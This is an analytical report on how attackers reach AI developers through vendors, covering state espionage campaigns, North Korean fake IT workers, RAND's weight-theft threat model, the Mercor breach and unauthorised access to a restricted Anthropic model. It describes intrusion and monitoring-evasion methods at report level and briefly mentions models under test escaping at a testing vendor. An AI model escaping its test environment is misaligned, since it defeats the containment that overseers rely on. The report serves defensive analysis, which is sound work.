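Microsoft (2025) reported in March that a Chinese espionage group it calls Silk Typhoon had begun targeting IT suppliers, including managed service providers and companies that make remote management tools. In attacks Microsoft had tracked since late 2024, the group stole keys and credentials associated with companies that provide cloud applications, manage cloud data, or control privileged logins for other organisations. SecurityWeek's *China Hackers Behind US Treasury Breach Caught Targeting IT Supply Chain* connects the group with recent intrusions at the US Treasury.

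Many of these were API keys, long strings of characters that one program sends to another instead of a username and password. If a company pays an outside service to back up its online files every night, the service needs a key or similar credential to fetch them. The backup runs automatically, with no one there to approve the login on a phone, so the key usually works without a second proof of identity. Anyone who copies it may be able to use it from elsewhere.

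Silk Typhoon used the keys to enter the accounts of the breached companies' customers. It then used an administrator account to search devices and collect data. In some cases it used a key to reset the default administrator account, created extra users, and cleared the logs of its actions. It also installed web shells, small programs on a web server that let an outsider send the server commands. The affected customers were mostly in state and local government and the IT sector. The group was interested in US government policy, legal proceedings, documents about law enforcement investigations, and other matters of concern to China.

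Microsoft did not say how many customers the group entered or how long it stayed, but it explained how the group could have kept its access. Many companies allow outside applications to read their email or files. Silk Typhoon took over applications that a victim had already approved and added its own passwords to them. Changing an employee's password afterwards would have done little to stop the group, because the application had its own permission. The group also compromised applications that serve many organisations at once, which could let it move from one customer to another.

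Some of its methods were less ingenious. It found corporate passwords that people had left in public code collections on GitHub, and they worked.

### BRICKSTORM and the 393 days

The best evidence that intruders still stay for a long time comes from a Google report, *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025). It describes intrusions that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, had been investigating in the United States since March 2025. The intruders installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM. The victims were mostly law firms, technology companies, providers of online software, and business process outsourcers, which do work such as payroll or customer service for other companies. Google attributes the campaign to a group it calls UNC5221 and to closely related groups, all suspected of links to China. Others have treated UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon as one group, but Google doesn't.

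Victims took an average of 393 days to discover the intruders. Assured (2025) compares this with an average of 11 days for cyber attacks in general. The comparison exaggerates the intruders' skill, because the general figure includes criminals who lock a company's files and then announce themselves to demand money, which spies have no reason to do. The 393-day average also covers only the intrusions that Mandiant investigated, and a few very long ones could have raised it.

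The figure could also be too low. In many cases the intruders had been inside for longer than the victim kept its logs, so the evidence of how they got in was gone. An investigator who can't find the first day of an intrusion has to count from the oldest surviving trace. The 18 months of logs that the Australian authorities recommended after Cloud Hopper would have covered the average case, but evidently many victims kept less.

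The intruders lasted so long partly because they put BRICKSTORM on equipment that often can't run the monitoring software companies install on laptops and servers. Examples are firewalls, email filters and the systems that manage virtual machines (computers that exist only as software on a larger one). Such equipment is often missing from the company's inventory as well. APT10, by contrast, had hidden on unimportant computers that administrators seldom checked.

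In at least two cases, the intruders used the virtual machine management system to copy an entire server, such as a domain controller, and took the stored passwords from the copy. They never switched the copy on, so the monitoring software installed on it never ran. According to one log that Google published, they made the copy at 03:37 and deleted it at 04:05.

The intrusions resembled Cloud Hopper in many other ways. The intruders usually worked from one compromised device and kept at least two in reserve. They were mostly active between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 09:00 to 18:00 in China. In one case they installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the victim began investigating and set it to stay silent until a date months later, much as the intruder in Australia had parked his malware.

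The later intrusions were harder to link across victims. PwC and BAE Systems had linked their cases partly through domain names that led to the same servers. In the BRICKSTORM cases, Yoder and colleagues found no control domain or malware sample that the intruders had used twice. A published list of malicious addresses would therefore do little to help the next victim.

Google judged with high confidence that the intruders attacked online software companies to reach their customers, or the data those companies held for them. John Hultquist, an analyst at Google, told Cybersecurity Dive that the group was "moving upstream where they can pick and choose their targets of interest". Google did not make the same formal judgement about the outsourcers, although it noted that intruders could use such victims to reach others. It did not say how many customers the intruders had entered, so the 393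 days measure time inside the companies that Mandiant examined, not inside their clients.

### A client entered through its MSP

A case reported in June 2026 adds details missing from Google's account. The Hacker News (2026) describes an investigation by the security company Volexity, which began in September 2025 at an unnamed organisation. Intruders had been inside for at least 18 months and had put BRICKSTORM on a device that synchronised the organisation's files with an online storage service. Volexity calls the group VerdantBamboo and says it overlaps with the group Google tracks as UNC5221.

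The intruders reached the device through the victim's remote-access system. From the device, they used stolen credentials to log in to the victim's Microsoft 365 account, which holds email and documents. Many companies block logins from unfamiliar places, but these logins appeared to come from inside the victim's network.

After the victim cleaned its systems, the intruders came back. This time they used stolen administrator credentials to log in to the firewall, gave themselves remote access through it, and put two more malicious programs on a storage device. One was probably a spare in case the other stopped working.

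The investigation led to the victim's managed service provider (MSP) only later. The MSP's firewall was infected with a version of BRICKSTORM written for that type of device, which the intruders had installed around the time they entered the client's network. Volexity believes they reached the client through the MSP.

This is a single case, and the word "believes" leaves room for another explanation. It is still the closest modern match to Cloud Hopper, and the clean-up failed in both. The stolen firewall credentials may have come from the MSP, but The Hacker News does not say so.

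### Calling the help desk

Criminals have used outsourcers without breaking into them by phoning their help desks, claiming to be a client's employee who can't log in, and asking for a new password.

Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, says hackers entered its network in August 2023 through its help-desk contractor, Cognizant. It sued Cognizant in a California court in July 2025 for about $380 million, alleging that the contractor's staff reset passwords and login protections for a caller without checking who he was. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it had performed reasonably, and that it was not responsible for Clorox's cyber security. These positions are partly compatible, because a contractor with no duty to defend a network may still be able to let someone into it.

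The British retailer Marks and Spencer suffered a similar attack in April 2025 and expected it to cost about £300 million in operating profit. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs that July that the attackers had used sophisticated impersonation involving a third party. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), one of the providers in Cloud Hopper, ran the retailer's help desk. TCS said nobody had compromised its own systems or users. Marks and Spencer ended the help-desk contract that summer, but both companies said the decision was unrelated to the attack and followed a tender that began in January.

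TCS's statement could be accurate and still leave open whether its help desk played a part. An outsourcer's employee can reset a password for the wrong person without any of the outsourcer's computers being compromised. A search for malware at the provider would have helped a great deal in Cloud Hopper, but it would find nothing in a case like this.

Getting a help desk to reset an employee's password suits criminals who act quickly better than it suits spies. The employee's old password stops working, and he is likely to report the problem the next morning. A criminal who plans to lock the company's files that week can accept this, but a spy who hopes to read its documents for a year would do better to copy the existing password.

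### From network links to keys and tokens

In Cloud Hopper, the intruders mostly moved from provider to client over a network connection, using an administrator's login. The 2026 MSP case suggests that this still works. Since Cloud Hopper, companies have moved more of their files and email to online services, and intruders can now also use the credentials for those services to get from provider to client. These credentials include API keys, as well as tokens that an application stores so that the user doesn't have to log in each time.

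The difference shows most clearly when a client tries to shut an intruder out.

| What the intruder uses | Example | What the client has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Network link and administrator login | Cloud Hopper | Disable the provider's accounts and remove any malware left behind |
| Reseller's administrator role | Nobelium, 2021 | Remove the role from the online account |
| API key | Silk Typhoon | Cancel the key and reverse any changes made with it |
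| Approved application | Silk Typhoon | Remove the added passwords or the application's permission |
| Help-desk reset | Clorox's allegation against Cognizant | Reset the login again and change how the help desk checks callers |

A firewall between the two companies does not protect against the middle three, because the intruder can go straight to the online service. The client needs that service's logs and needs to know which keys and applications exist. An employee can often connect a new application to the company's files in a minute or two without telling IT, whereas the older kind of link required someone to configure a network.

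## Which outside firms an AI developer lets in, and why early engagements count

An AI start-up can collect a dozen outside connections before it has trained its own model. A developer with 15 employees, nearly all researchers, might pay a local IT company in its first month to set up its laptops and email. It might also find two engineers through a recruiting platform and hire a freelancer to write the software that collects its training data. A year later, it might pay a labeling firm to rate its first model's answers. Each of these sensible decisions gives someone outside the company a login, a set of files or a say in who joins.

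Managed service providers (MSPs) suited APT10 because they held administrator credentials, had a standing connection to each client, and served many clients at once. Few of the start-up's other vendors have all three features. The timings in this table are estimates of when a company first needs the work, and a well-funded developer may do everything sooner.

| Outside firm | What it usually holds | When a young developer engages it | What it shares with an MSP | What it lacks |
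|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT outsourcer | Administrator credentials for laptops, email and files | First months, before it has IT staff | Everything: it is an MSP | Nothing |
| Help desk | The power to reset passwords and login protections | With the IT outsourcer, or later as a separate contract | Can let someone in as any employee | Often has no access to servers |
| Identity service | The accounts through which staff log in to everything else | With the first employees | Many clients, and control of every connected application | Its staff rarely work inside client systems |
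| Data-labeling vendor | Training data, instructions, sometimes access to an unreleased model | When it starts to train or adapt models | Many clients, continuing work | Administrator credentials |
| Recruiting or staffing platform | Applicants' identities, CVs and interviews | With the first hires | Many clients, and influence over who gets a login | A connection to the network |
| Individual contractor | Source code, cloud accounts, sometimes administrator credentials | First weeks | A genuine login, often from far away | Usually has few clients |
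| Outside tester | Access to models before release, and reports on their weaknesses | Once it has a model worth testing | Several clients | Standing administrator access |

### Administrators, labelers and contractors

The start-up's IT company has the same kind of power over it that Hewlett Packard had over its clients. An identity service, a less obvious case, runs the login page employees use to reach their other applications, so one password and one approval on a phone open email, code and files. The service's own staff seldom need to enter a client's systems, but anyone with the administrator role in the developer's account can create a login for an employee who doesn't exist. At a start-up this small, the IT company probably holds that role too, so an attacker who stole one technician's login could reach everything.

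Labeling firms have less power but see more of the developer's ideas. Kannegieter argues in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing are key to recent progress because they supply data in fields that the public web covers badly. For example, a developer can't learn how a radiologist reads a difficult scan by downloading web pages, so it pays a firm that recruits radiologists. The firm holds the finished data, the experts' personal details, and instructions that may show what the developer wants its next model to do. The files that hackers claimed to have stolen from Mercor in March 2026 included candidate profiles, video interviews and source code.

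This ordinarily doesn't give the labelers access to the developer's network, because they only use a web page. They can question the model even if it is unreleased, and someone who collected enough answers could train a cheaper imitation, but the page returns only text, not the weights. Exceptions tend to come from convenience. A researcher might add the labeling firm's project manager to the developer's internal chat, where colleagues paste passwords, or share a folder using a key that also opens neighboring folders.

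Recruiting and labeling overlap more than the table suggests. Mercor, a labeling firm, calls itself an "AI recruiting platform", and according to Kannegieter it pays contractors more than $1.5 million a day. A firm like this has to check the identities of a large and changing workforce, and the developer has to rely on those checks.

An individual contractor may have more access than anyone at the labeling firm. Conant and Tilley (2025), in *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, note that software development jobs often require elevated access to sensitive data and systems, and employers often grant it from the first day. The freelancer who writes the start-up's data-collection software needs its source code and its cloud account, and may be the only person who understands how the two fit together. That would make the freelancer's access awkward to remove when the job ends.

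### North Korean workers and the hiring route

North Korea has used this route thousands of times, placing IT workers in foreign companies under false names, mainly to earn wages that help pay for its weapons programmes. According to IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued jointly by several governments, the workers register on hiring and contracting platforms with forged or borrowed identity documents. Sometimes they pay a proxy to attend the interview or meet the employer in person.

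Once a worker has the job, the employer sends a laptop to what it thinks is his home. The address belongs to a facilitator, who may keep dozens of these laptops running in a "laptop farm". The worker controls his laptop from abroad using remote desktop software. In the employer's logs, he appears to be an American employee connecting from an American house, much as APT10 appeared in its victims' logs to be a technician connecting from the provider's address.

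Conant and Tilley, of the identity service Okta, linked just over 130 false identities to more than 6,500 first interviews at about 5,000 companies up to mid-2025. At most 10% of the candidates went on to a follow-up interview, and the researchers were less confident about what happened after that. Okta sells login products and benefits if employers worry about impostors. But its count covers only the identities it tracked, so the true number of attempts is probably much higher.

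Other evidence confirms that some of them get hired. The security company Huntress documented at least five successful cases in 2026 linked to one group, according to ITPro's *Fake IT worker schemes are ramping up*. Nine security officials told reporters that every Fortune 500 company they had met had accidentally hired a North Korean worker, according to Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025). Security officials mostly meet companies with security problems, so these companies aren't a representative sample. Axios also mentions a small cryptocurrency start-up, a closer comparison for a young AI developer, that had North Korean workers on its payroll for almost two years.

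One American case affected an AI company. In April 2026 a federal judge sentenced Kejia Wang, of New Jersey, to nine years in prison for his part in a scheme that placed workers at more than 100 American companies, according to Fortune (2026). His network used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans and brought in over $5 million in wages. The Justice Department says the workers also obtained source code and sensitive data, including export-controlled military data from a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. In the contractor's case, someone overseas had unauthorised remote access for just over ten weeks, from 19 January to 2 April 2024.

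The workers still mainly want money, and Conant and Tilley judged that they apply to AI companies opportunistically, because those companies are hiring. Interviews at AI-focused organisations have risen markedly since mid-2023, but so has the number of jobs. The scheme is therefore a limited precedent for espionage. But it shows that a government with modest resources can repeatedly get its people past ordinary hiring checks, and an intelligence service that wanted secrets more than wages could use the same forged papers and laptop farms.

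James Collier of Google told the Financial Times that employers typically don't view recruiting systems as a security concern, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Worker Scams Swamp Remote Hires* (2026). When his team told one client about a North Korean on its staff, the client asked whether the team was sure, because he was one of its best employees. A good worker attracts little suspicion and may get more access every year.

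The route becomes more dangerous when the impostor works for a vendor. Recorded Future's Alexander Leslie told ITPro that the workers seek undetected footholds in software services, staffing and consulting firms, among others. If the start-up's IT company hires one of them as a technician, he gets administrator credentials for all its clients without breaking into anything. The start-up may check its own two engineers carefully but never learn the technician's name. Conant and Tilley advised clients to ask for the same identity checks on a provider's staff as on their own.

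### One tester for several developers

Outside testers usually arrive late, because a developer first needs a model worth testing, but the few that exist work for the biggest companies. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that incidents at the three developers had one supplier in common, Irregular, which tests how AI models behave in attacks on computer systems. The incidents were escapes by models under test, not intrusions by spies, and they are not evidence that anyone has stolen data from Irregular.

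Few people know how to test whether a model can break into a network, so competing developers hire the same ones. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, also co-wrote a leading study of how attackers might steal model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page on Irregular's website. That isn't improper, since specialists in attacks are well placed to study them. But an intruder at a testing firm could learn from its files which defences failed at several developers, and could use its testing access to run models that aren't available to the public.

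A tester still needs much less access than an MSP. It needs to put questions to a model and see what the model does, which it can do over a few weeks through the developer's own interface, without a copy of the weights. How much more access Irregular's clients give it is not public.

### RAND's threat model

The study that Lahav co-wrote (RAND, 2024) is the usual starting point for thinking about theft from AI developers. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways an attacker might access a developer's weights. It included a method if it had worked in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several said they knew of secret cases. Experts then helped to score each method from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced state operations.

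Several of the 38 attack vectors RAND lists involve outside firms. The supply chain category covers the services and equipment a developer uses, the outside code it builds into its own, and "vendors with access to information". The human intelligence category includes "candidate placement", in which an attacker gets its own person hired. A help-desk caller who pretends to be an employee would come under social engineering. RAND also lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data, and a vendor's server is an obvious place for one.

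RAND counted an attack as successful only if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. The attack did not have to obtain the weights by itself, but breaking into a random company device with no useful permissions did not count. By that test, stealing a login from the start-up's IT outsourcer is a success, but stealing one to the labeling page usually isn't.

The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking, but their scores for supply chain attacks and human intelligence varied widely. RAND's estimates are therefore least certain for the routes that matter most here, although the experts agreed that insiders were a significant risk. RAND also wrote that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, which is somewhat longer than the 393-day average in the BRICKSTORM cases.

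The 2024 study covered only weights. It left out training data, partly because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it, so the study offers little on much of what a labeling firm holds. In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues) filled part of this gap by extending RAND's method to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It drew on 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal or leak them.

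This extension makes vendors without administrator rights look more important. A large model's weights can take up terabytes, and defenders can notice a transfer of that size, but an insight may fit into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and that the risk generally grows with the number of employees or contractors who work with them. Their definition excludes raw datasets but includes new methods of curating data and of improving a model after its main training. A labeling firm's ratings would therefore not count as an insight, but its rating guide for workers might.

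Both RAND studies advise developers to start early. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a company that may one day need protection against the strongest states should plan now for measures that take years, including staff vetting and supplier checks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) began to turn RAND's highest security level into a detailed standard for AI data centres. A 15-person company will not build to that standard, but it can at least avoid giving out access that it will later struggle to trace.

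### The timing argument

The case for worrying about early vendors has three premises. A young developer grants access when nobody is checking carefully, some of that access remains after it is no longer needed, and what it can reach becomes far more valuable later.

The evidence for light checking comes mainly from hiring. Conant and Tilley think that the rush to expand engineering teams at AI companies can make screening less rigorous, and Collier's remark about recruiting is consistent with this. For other vendors, light checking is a common-sense assumption. A company with 15 employees has no security department to review an IT outsourcer's contract, and its founders would rather work on the model.

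Access plausibly outlasts the work it was granted for, but there is little public evidence of how often this happens at AI developers. Nobody is responsible for closing an account unless the company assigns someone to do it. By the time the freelancer finishes, the researcher who hired him may have left, and removing his key might break the software he wrote. In one documented case, Silk Typhoon used applications that its victims had previously approved, although Microsoft did not say how old those approvals were.

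The safest premise is that a developer that succeeds becomes more valuable to steal from. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief who copies the weights avoids that kind of cost. Most start-ups never train anything comparable, so an intruder who chose one at random would probably wait for years and get nothing. An intruder at a vendor with many AI clients would not have to guess which of them will succeed.

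If the premises hold, the danger can take two forms. In one, an intruder compromises the IT outsourcer in the developer's first year and is still there in its fourth. In the other, the outsourcer is uncompromised for three years and the developer replaces it but forgets to close its account. In the fourth year, an intruder finds the login on the outsourcer's server. The second form requires no patience from the intruder, because the developer has left the account open.

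Labelers rarely hold administrator rights, so a long-lived foothold in most labeling firms gives an attacker only more labeling data. That is a good reason to worry less about these firms than about IT outsourcers, but a weaker one when the data or instructions are worth stealing, or when the firm has access to the developer's chat and files.

Young companies also replace their systems often. The start-up may change its laptops, cloud platform and office within three years, and discarding an old laptop removes any malware on it. Accounts last longer than machines, because a company that moves to a new email system usually copies its list of users across. If the freelancer is still on the list, his account is copied too, and an intruder who controls it keeps that foothold.

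Stolen logins also expire, so a password copied in the first year may be useless by the second. APT10 regularly checked its stolen passwords and stole new ones. An intruder inside the vendor can do the same, because whenever the developer issues a new password, the vendor's staff type it into a computer the intruder controls. Expiry works much better against someone who stole a login once and has since lost access to the vendor's systems. It doesn't help with keys that have no expiry date.

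The most serious doubt is whether a state would have a motive to break into a small AI company's vendor and wait for the company to grow. There is no public case of this, and APT10 collected what was already valuable. An intruder at a large outsourcer can steal from its other clients, such as aircraft makers and banks, while waiting. But a spy has little reason to enter a 20-person IT company whose other clients are dentists. For a start-up that uses a local IT company like this, a forgotten account is a more realistic danger than a spy who waits for years.

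Unlike access, techniques also lose value as they age. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer using two-year-old methods would need roughly eight times as much computing power as one using current methods to reach the same performance. An intruder who copied a start-up's methods in its first year and then lost access would be left with methods that were going out of date.

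### A worked example

Nobody can measure the rate of unnoticed compromises, so this example uses invented numbers to show how much these points matter. Suppose a developer has 20 vendors, each with an independent 1% chance per year of a compromise that nobody notices, and that half of all footholds survive each further year.

If we count only the last year, each vendor has a 99% chance of being clean. The chance that all 20 are clean is 0.99^20, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one live foothold.

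Older footholds add to this risk. Each vendor has a 1% chance of a foothold from the last year, a 0.5% chance of one surviving from the year before, and a 0.25% chance of one surviving from the year before that. The chance that a vendor has none is 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9975, or about 98.3%. The chance that all 20 vendors have none is about 70%, so the chance of at least one live foothold is about 30%.

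Most footholds don't lead to anything important. If only one in ten gives a path to something the developer would hate to lose, each yearly chance falls to a tenth of its earlier value, and the three-year figure falls to about 3.4%. A start-up might reasonably spend its money elsewhere at that level of risk, but it is high enough to worry a company whose model cost $100 million.

The objections about replaced systems and expired logins are really arguments about the survival rate.

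| Footholds surviving each further year | At least one live foothold, counting three years | If one in ten leads anywhere important |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 30% | 3.4% |
| 80% | 39% | 4.8% |

If the survival rate is 10%, earlier engagements make little difference, because the three-year figure is only two percentage points above the one-year figure. The intruders' long stays in Cloud Hopper suggest a higher rate, but they come from cases that investigators found interesting enough to reconstruct.

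Even at 50%, recent break-ins contribute most of the risk. The chance that a foothold from the oldest of the three years is still active at any of the 20 vendors is about 5%, or 0.5% if one in ten footholds gives access to anything important. Intruders who entered in that first year therefore add little to the total risk, unless footholds last much longer than assumed here.

Forgotten accounts make a bigger difference. Suppose 8 of the 20 vendors finished their work long ago and still have access. If the developer had closed those accounts, only 12 vendors would have access, and the 30% would fall to 19%. In this example, early engagements count mainly because they increase the number of vendors with access.

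The one-in-ten figure also obscures large differences between vendors. It might be nine in ten for an IT outsourcer and one in a hundred for a labeling firm with a single web page. A developer that wanted to rely on this arithmetic would estimate a separate figure for each vendor, and would probably find that two or three vendors accounted for most of the risk.

### When vendors share a supplier

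The calculation assumes that the 20 vendors fail independently, but real vendors often don't. Six of them might use the same remote-access tool, and ten might log in through the same identity service. An intruder who compromises either supplier could reach several vendors in a week.

If all 20 vendors depend on one supplier, and all of their 1% yearly risk comes from it, they are compromised together or not at all. The chance of at least one foothold in the last year then drops from 18% to 1%, but an intruder who gets in reaches all 20. The average number of compromised vendors stays the same, at 0.2 per year.

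A mixture is more realistic. If half of each vendor's risk is its own and half comes from the shared supplier, the chance of at least one foothold in the last year is about 10%. The chance that all 20 vendors are compromised at once is 0.5%, compared with 1 in 10 to the power of 40 if they were independent. The developer has fewer bad years than it would with independent vendors, but the worst year is far worse. In that year, the developer would have to change every vendor's credentials at the same time, while the people who normally do that work are dealing with their own intruder.

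These figures hold each vendor's risk at 1%, which is probably too low for a shared supplier. Spies put more effort into breaching a company that gives them access to many others, as APT10 did with MSPs. But a shared supplier may have better security than its customers could afford on their own, so sharing can lower the risk for a 20-person IT company even though it makes the supplier a better target.

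Irregular's position raises the same issue for the whole industry. A tester is only one vendor among many to each client. If three developers used three separate testers, each with a 1% yearly chance of compromise, there would be about a 3% chance that at least one developer was exposed and almost no chance that all three were. If they shared one tester, the chance of any exposure would fall to 1%, but a compromise would expose all three.

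## Breaches at AI developers' vendors in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026, criminals stole files from Mercor, a labeling firm that recruits experts and supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor was founded in 2023. Its annualised revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in six months of 2025, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), and investors valued it at $10 billion that October. A company growing that fast has much the same trouble checking its suppliers as a young AI developer does.

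The thieves got in through LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. A group called TeamPCP had inserted code into it that steals credentials. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*), so TeamPCP probably didn't choose Mercor for its clients. It spread its code as widely as it could and waited to see what the stolen credentials would open. APT10, by contrast, targeted service providers because of their clients.

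### What the thieves claimed and what Mercor confirmed

Kannegieter reports that on 30 March a group calling itself Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. The group published samples that appeared to include messages from Slack (a workplace chat service), internal support tickets, and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

Mercor has confirmed much less. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts, dates the intrusion to 24 to 30 March and acknowledges that the intruder downloaded data. In a public update on 25 June, Mercor (2026) said that its investigation was complete and summarised the results.

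| | Claims by Lapsus$ or in lawsuits | What Mercor has confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Amount taken | About 4 terabytes | The intruder downloaded data; no total |
| Experts' personal data | Details of more than 40,000 people, who may include some customers | Sensitive information of a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |
| Clients' data | Internal messages and tickets, perhaps clients' project secrets | A "very limited" effect on customer information |
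| Source code | 939 gigabytes | Nothing in the letter or the update |

The claim that the Mercor breach exposed about 4 terabytes comes from the people who were trying to sell the files, and they had reason to exaggerate. The Next Web attributed the figure to Mercor, but neither the letter nor the update contains any such figure.

The two accounts of the personal data could both be true. Forty thousand people would be 0.8% of five million, which Mercor could honestly call a very limited subset.

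Even if the 4-terabyte figure is accurate, it is a poor measure of what an AI developer lost. About 3 terabytes were reportedly video recordings and identity documents, and video files are large. The instructions for rating a developer's next model might fill 20 pages and take up less space than one second of interview video, but they would be more useful to a competitor.

Mercor attributes the small effect on clients to many of them using their own platforms. A radiologist whom Mercor recruits may log in to an AI developer's website and write her answers there, so the finished data never reaches Mercor's servers. This explanation is plausible, and the arrangement would have protected those clients from most of what a thief could do at Mercor, but it does not cover the remaining clients, whose work was on Mercor's systems.

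If one allegation in the lawsuits is right, Mercor may also have held some of a client's work even when all of it was done on the client's own platform. The law firm Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* describes a complaint alleging that monitoring tools took screenshots of people's devices while they worked. If the radiologist was questioning an unreleased model on the developer's website at the time, a screenshot would have copied the model's answer, and perhaps the instructions beside it, out of the developer's platform. Mercor disputes the lawsuits' claims, and no court appears to have ruled on them.

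The security firms Mandiant and Latacora helped with the investigation. Mercor published its own short summary, which it wrote while trying to keep its customers. Mercor says it gave each customer findings specific to that customer, so OpenAI and Anthropic may know much more than the public does.

Mercor also says that it detected and blocked the intruder quickly. He had access for up to a week, much less time than the intruders had at Hewlett Packard. But his access ended the day Lapsus$ announced the theft, and it is unclear from Mercor's letter whether its staff found him first or learned of him from the announcement.

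### Who took the data, and who could buy it

Many criminal groups now use the name Lapsus$, so it gives investigators very little help in identifying an attacker. Allan Liska, an analyst at Recorded Future, told WIRED that nothing connected the sellers to the original group. His comments appear in the copy of WIRED's report in AI News' *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach*. WIRED's report described TeamPCP or someone linked to it as the most likely attacker.

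Liska called TeamPCP "definitely financially motivated" but did not rule out a political motive. The group had released a program that wiped data on cloud systems set to Farsi or to Iran's time zone. This is hard to explain by money alone, but it is not evidence that a government directed the group, and it has no obvious connection with Mercor. Kannegieter said more sophisticated hackers might also have been in Mercor's systems, but described this as speculation.

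The seller reportedly asked $1 million for a copy of the files, less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day, and did not promise exclusivity. Kannegieter expects AI companies that are trying to catch up, especially those in China, to seek such data.

One reason to suspect a state in Cloud Hopper was that the stolen commercial data didn't appear on criminal markets. A state could have bought the Mercor files, however, so identifying the thief doesn't establish who ended up with the data. An intelligence service that bought them through an intermediary would have got part of what a break-in could provide, at little risk, but only a snapshot from March 2026 and no continuing access.

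### How clients and contractors responded

Within days, Meta indefinitely paused all its work with Mercor. OpenAI kept its projects going but began investigating whether the breach had exposed its training data. It said the incident did not affect its users' data. Anthropic did not immediately respond to WIRED.

Contractors on Meta's projects were told the least. They could no longer log hours, and Mercor did not tell them exactly why. In the Slack channel for one Meta project, called Chordus, a project leader said only that Mercor was "currently reassessing the project scope". WIRED also learned that Chordus was meant to teach AI models to check their answers against several internet sources. A rival who saw only that channel's name and description would learn something about Meta's plans, even without any of the training data.

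Most of the experts whose data the intruder had taken waited nearly three months for details. Mercor sent a general email in early April and individual notices on 25 and 26 June. The company said that identifying the personal information took a long time. That is plausible if much of it was in video, but an individual warning in April would have helped anyone whose identity documents were for sale by then.

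Contractors began suing Mercor on 1 April. At least four cases reached the federal court for the Northern District of California that month, according to HR Dive. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reported at least seven in total by 23 April. Some plaintiffs also allege that, before the theft, Mercor shared recordings of contractors' screens with clients and used job interviews to train AI models.

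Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us" in recent months. But Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta says it has ended all its work with Mercor. Mercor may not count Meta as a frontier lab. Either way, most of the big customers evidently stayed, perhaps because they couldn't easily replace a firm that can find several hundred radiologists at short notice.

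### The group that used Mythos Preview

Some of Mercor's stolen data reportedly helped a handful of people in a private online forum to use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic considered the model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. On 7 April 2026, eight days after the Lapsus$ announcement, Anthropic announced that a limited number of companies could test the model. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), the forum group got access the same day. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documentation that its reporters had seen.

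The members look for unreleased AI models as a hobby and use automated programs to search public websites for details that companies have posted by mistake. To use Mythos, they needed its online location and a login that worked there.

They guessed the location from the format that Anthropic had used for other models. Bloomberg's source said the Mercor breach had revealed this format, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. The login came from a member who had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models for another company, which Bloomberg did not name. That work gave the member permission to use some of Anthropic's models and evaluation software.

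The contractor's login was probably more important than the Mercor data. Knowing a model's address is not enough to use it, and for the plan to work, the login must also have given access to a model the contractor was not supposed to use. The Mercor data may only have saved the group some guessing, since its members already collected similar details from public websites. Bloomberg's source also did not explain, at least in the published extracts, how the group got to see files that criminals were trying to sell.

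Even so, the sequence was unusual. Somebody stole information from one vendor, and somebody else used it to misuse access that came through another. A review of either vendor alone would not have revealed the combination. The contractor didn't need to break into the computers of the company that hired him, so this could have happened even if their security was perfect.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Anthropic does not appear to have published fuller findings since.

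As far as anyone has reported, the group used the model but did not steal its weights. Its members sent text to the computers running Mythos and received text back. Anthropic could end their access by cancelling the login, but that would not stop a thief who had copied the weights.

Using a model can still do harm, and Mythos was good at finding security holes. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla had used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. A hostile user could have looked for similar holes without reporting them. Bloomberg reported that this group used Mythos only for harmless tasks. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, two weeks after getting in. According to ForkLog, its members could also use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

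David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence that China had. His underlying argument is more persuasive: about 40 companies had received access, which probably meant thousands of people, and a spy could bribe, impersonate or hack any of them. Hobbyists got in within a day, which suggests that an intelligence service could have done so without much trouble, though it doesn't prove that one did.

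### Fireworks AI and its customers' keys

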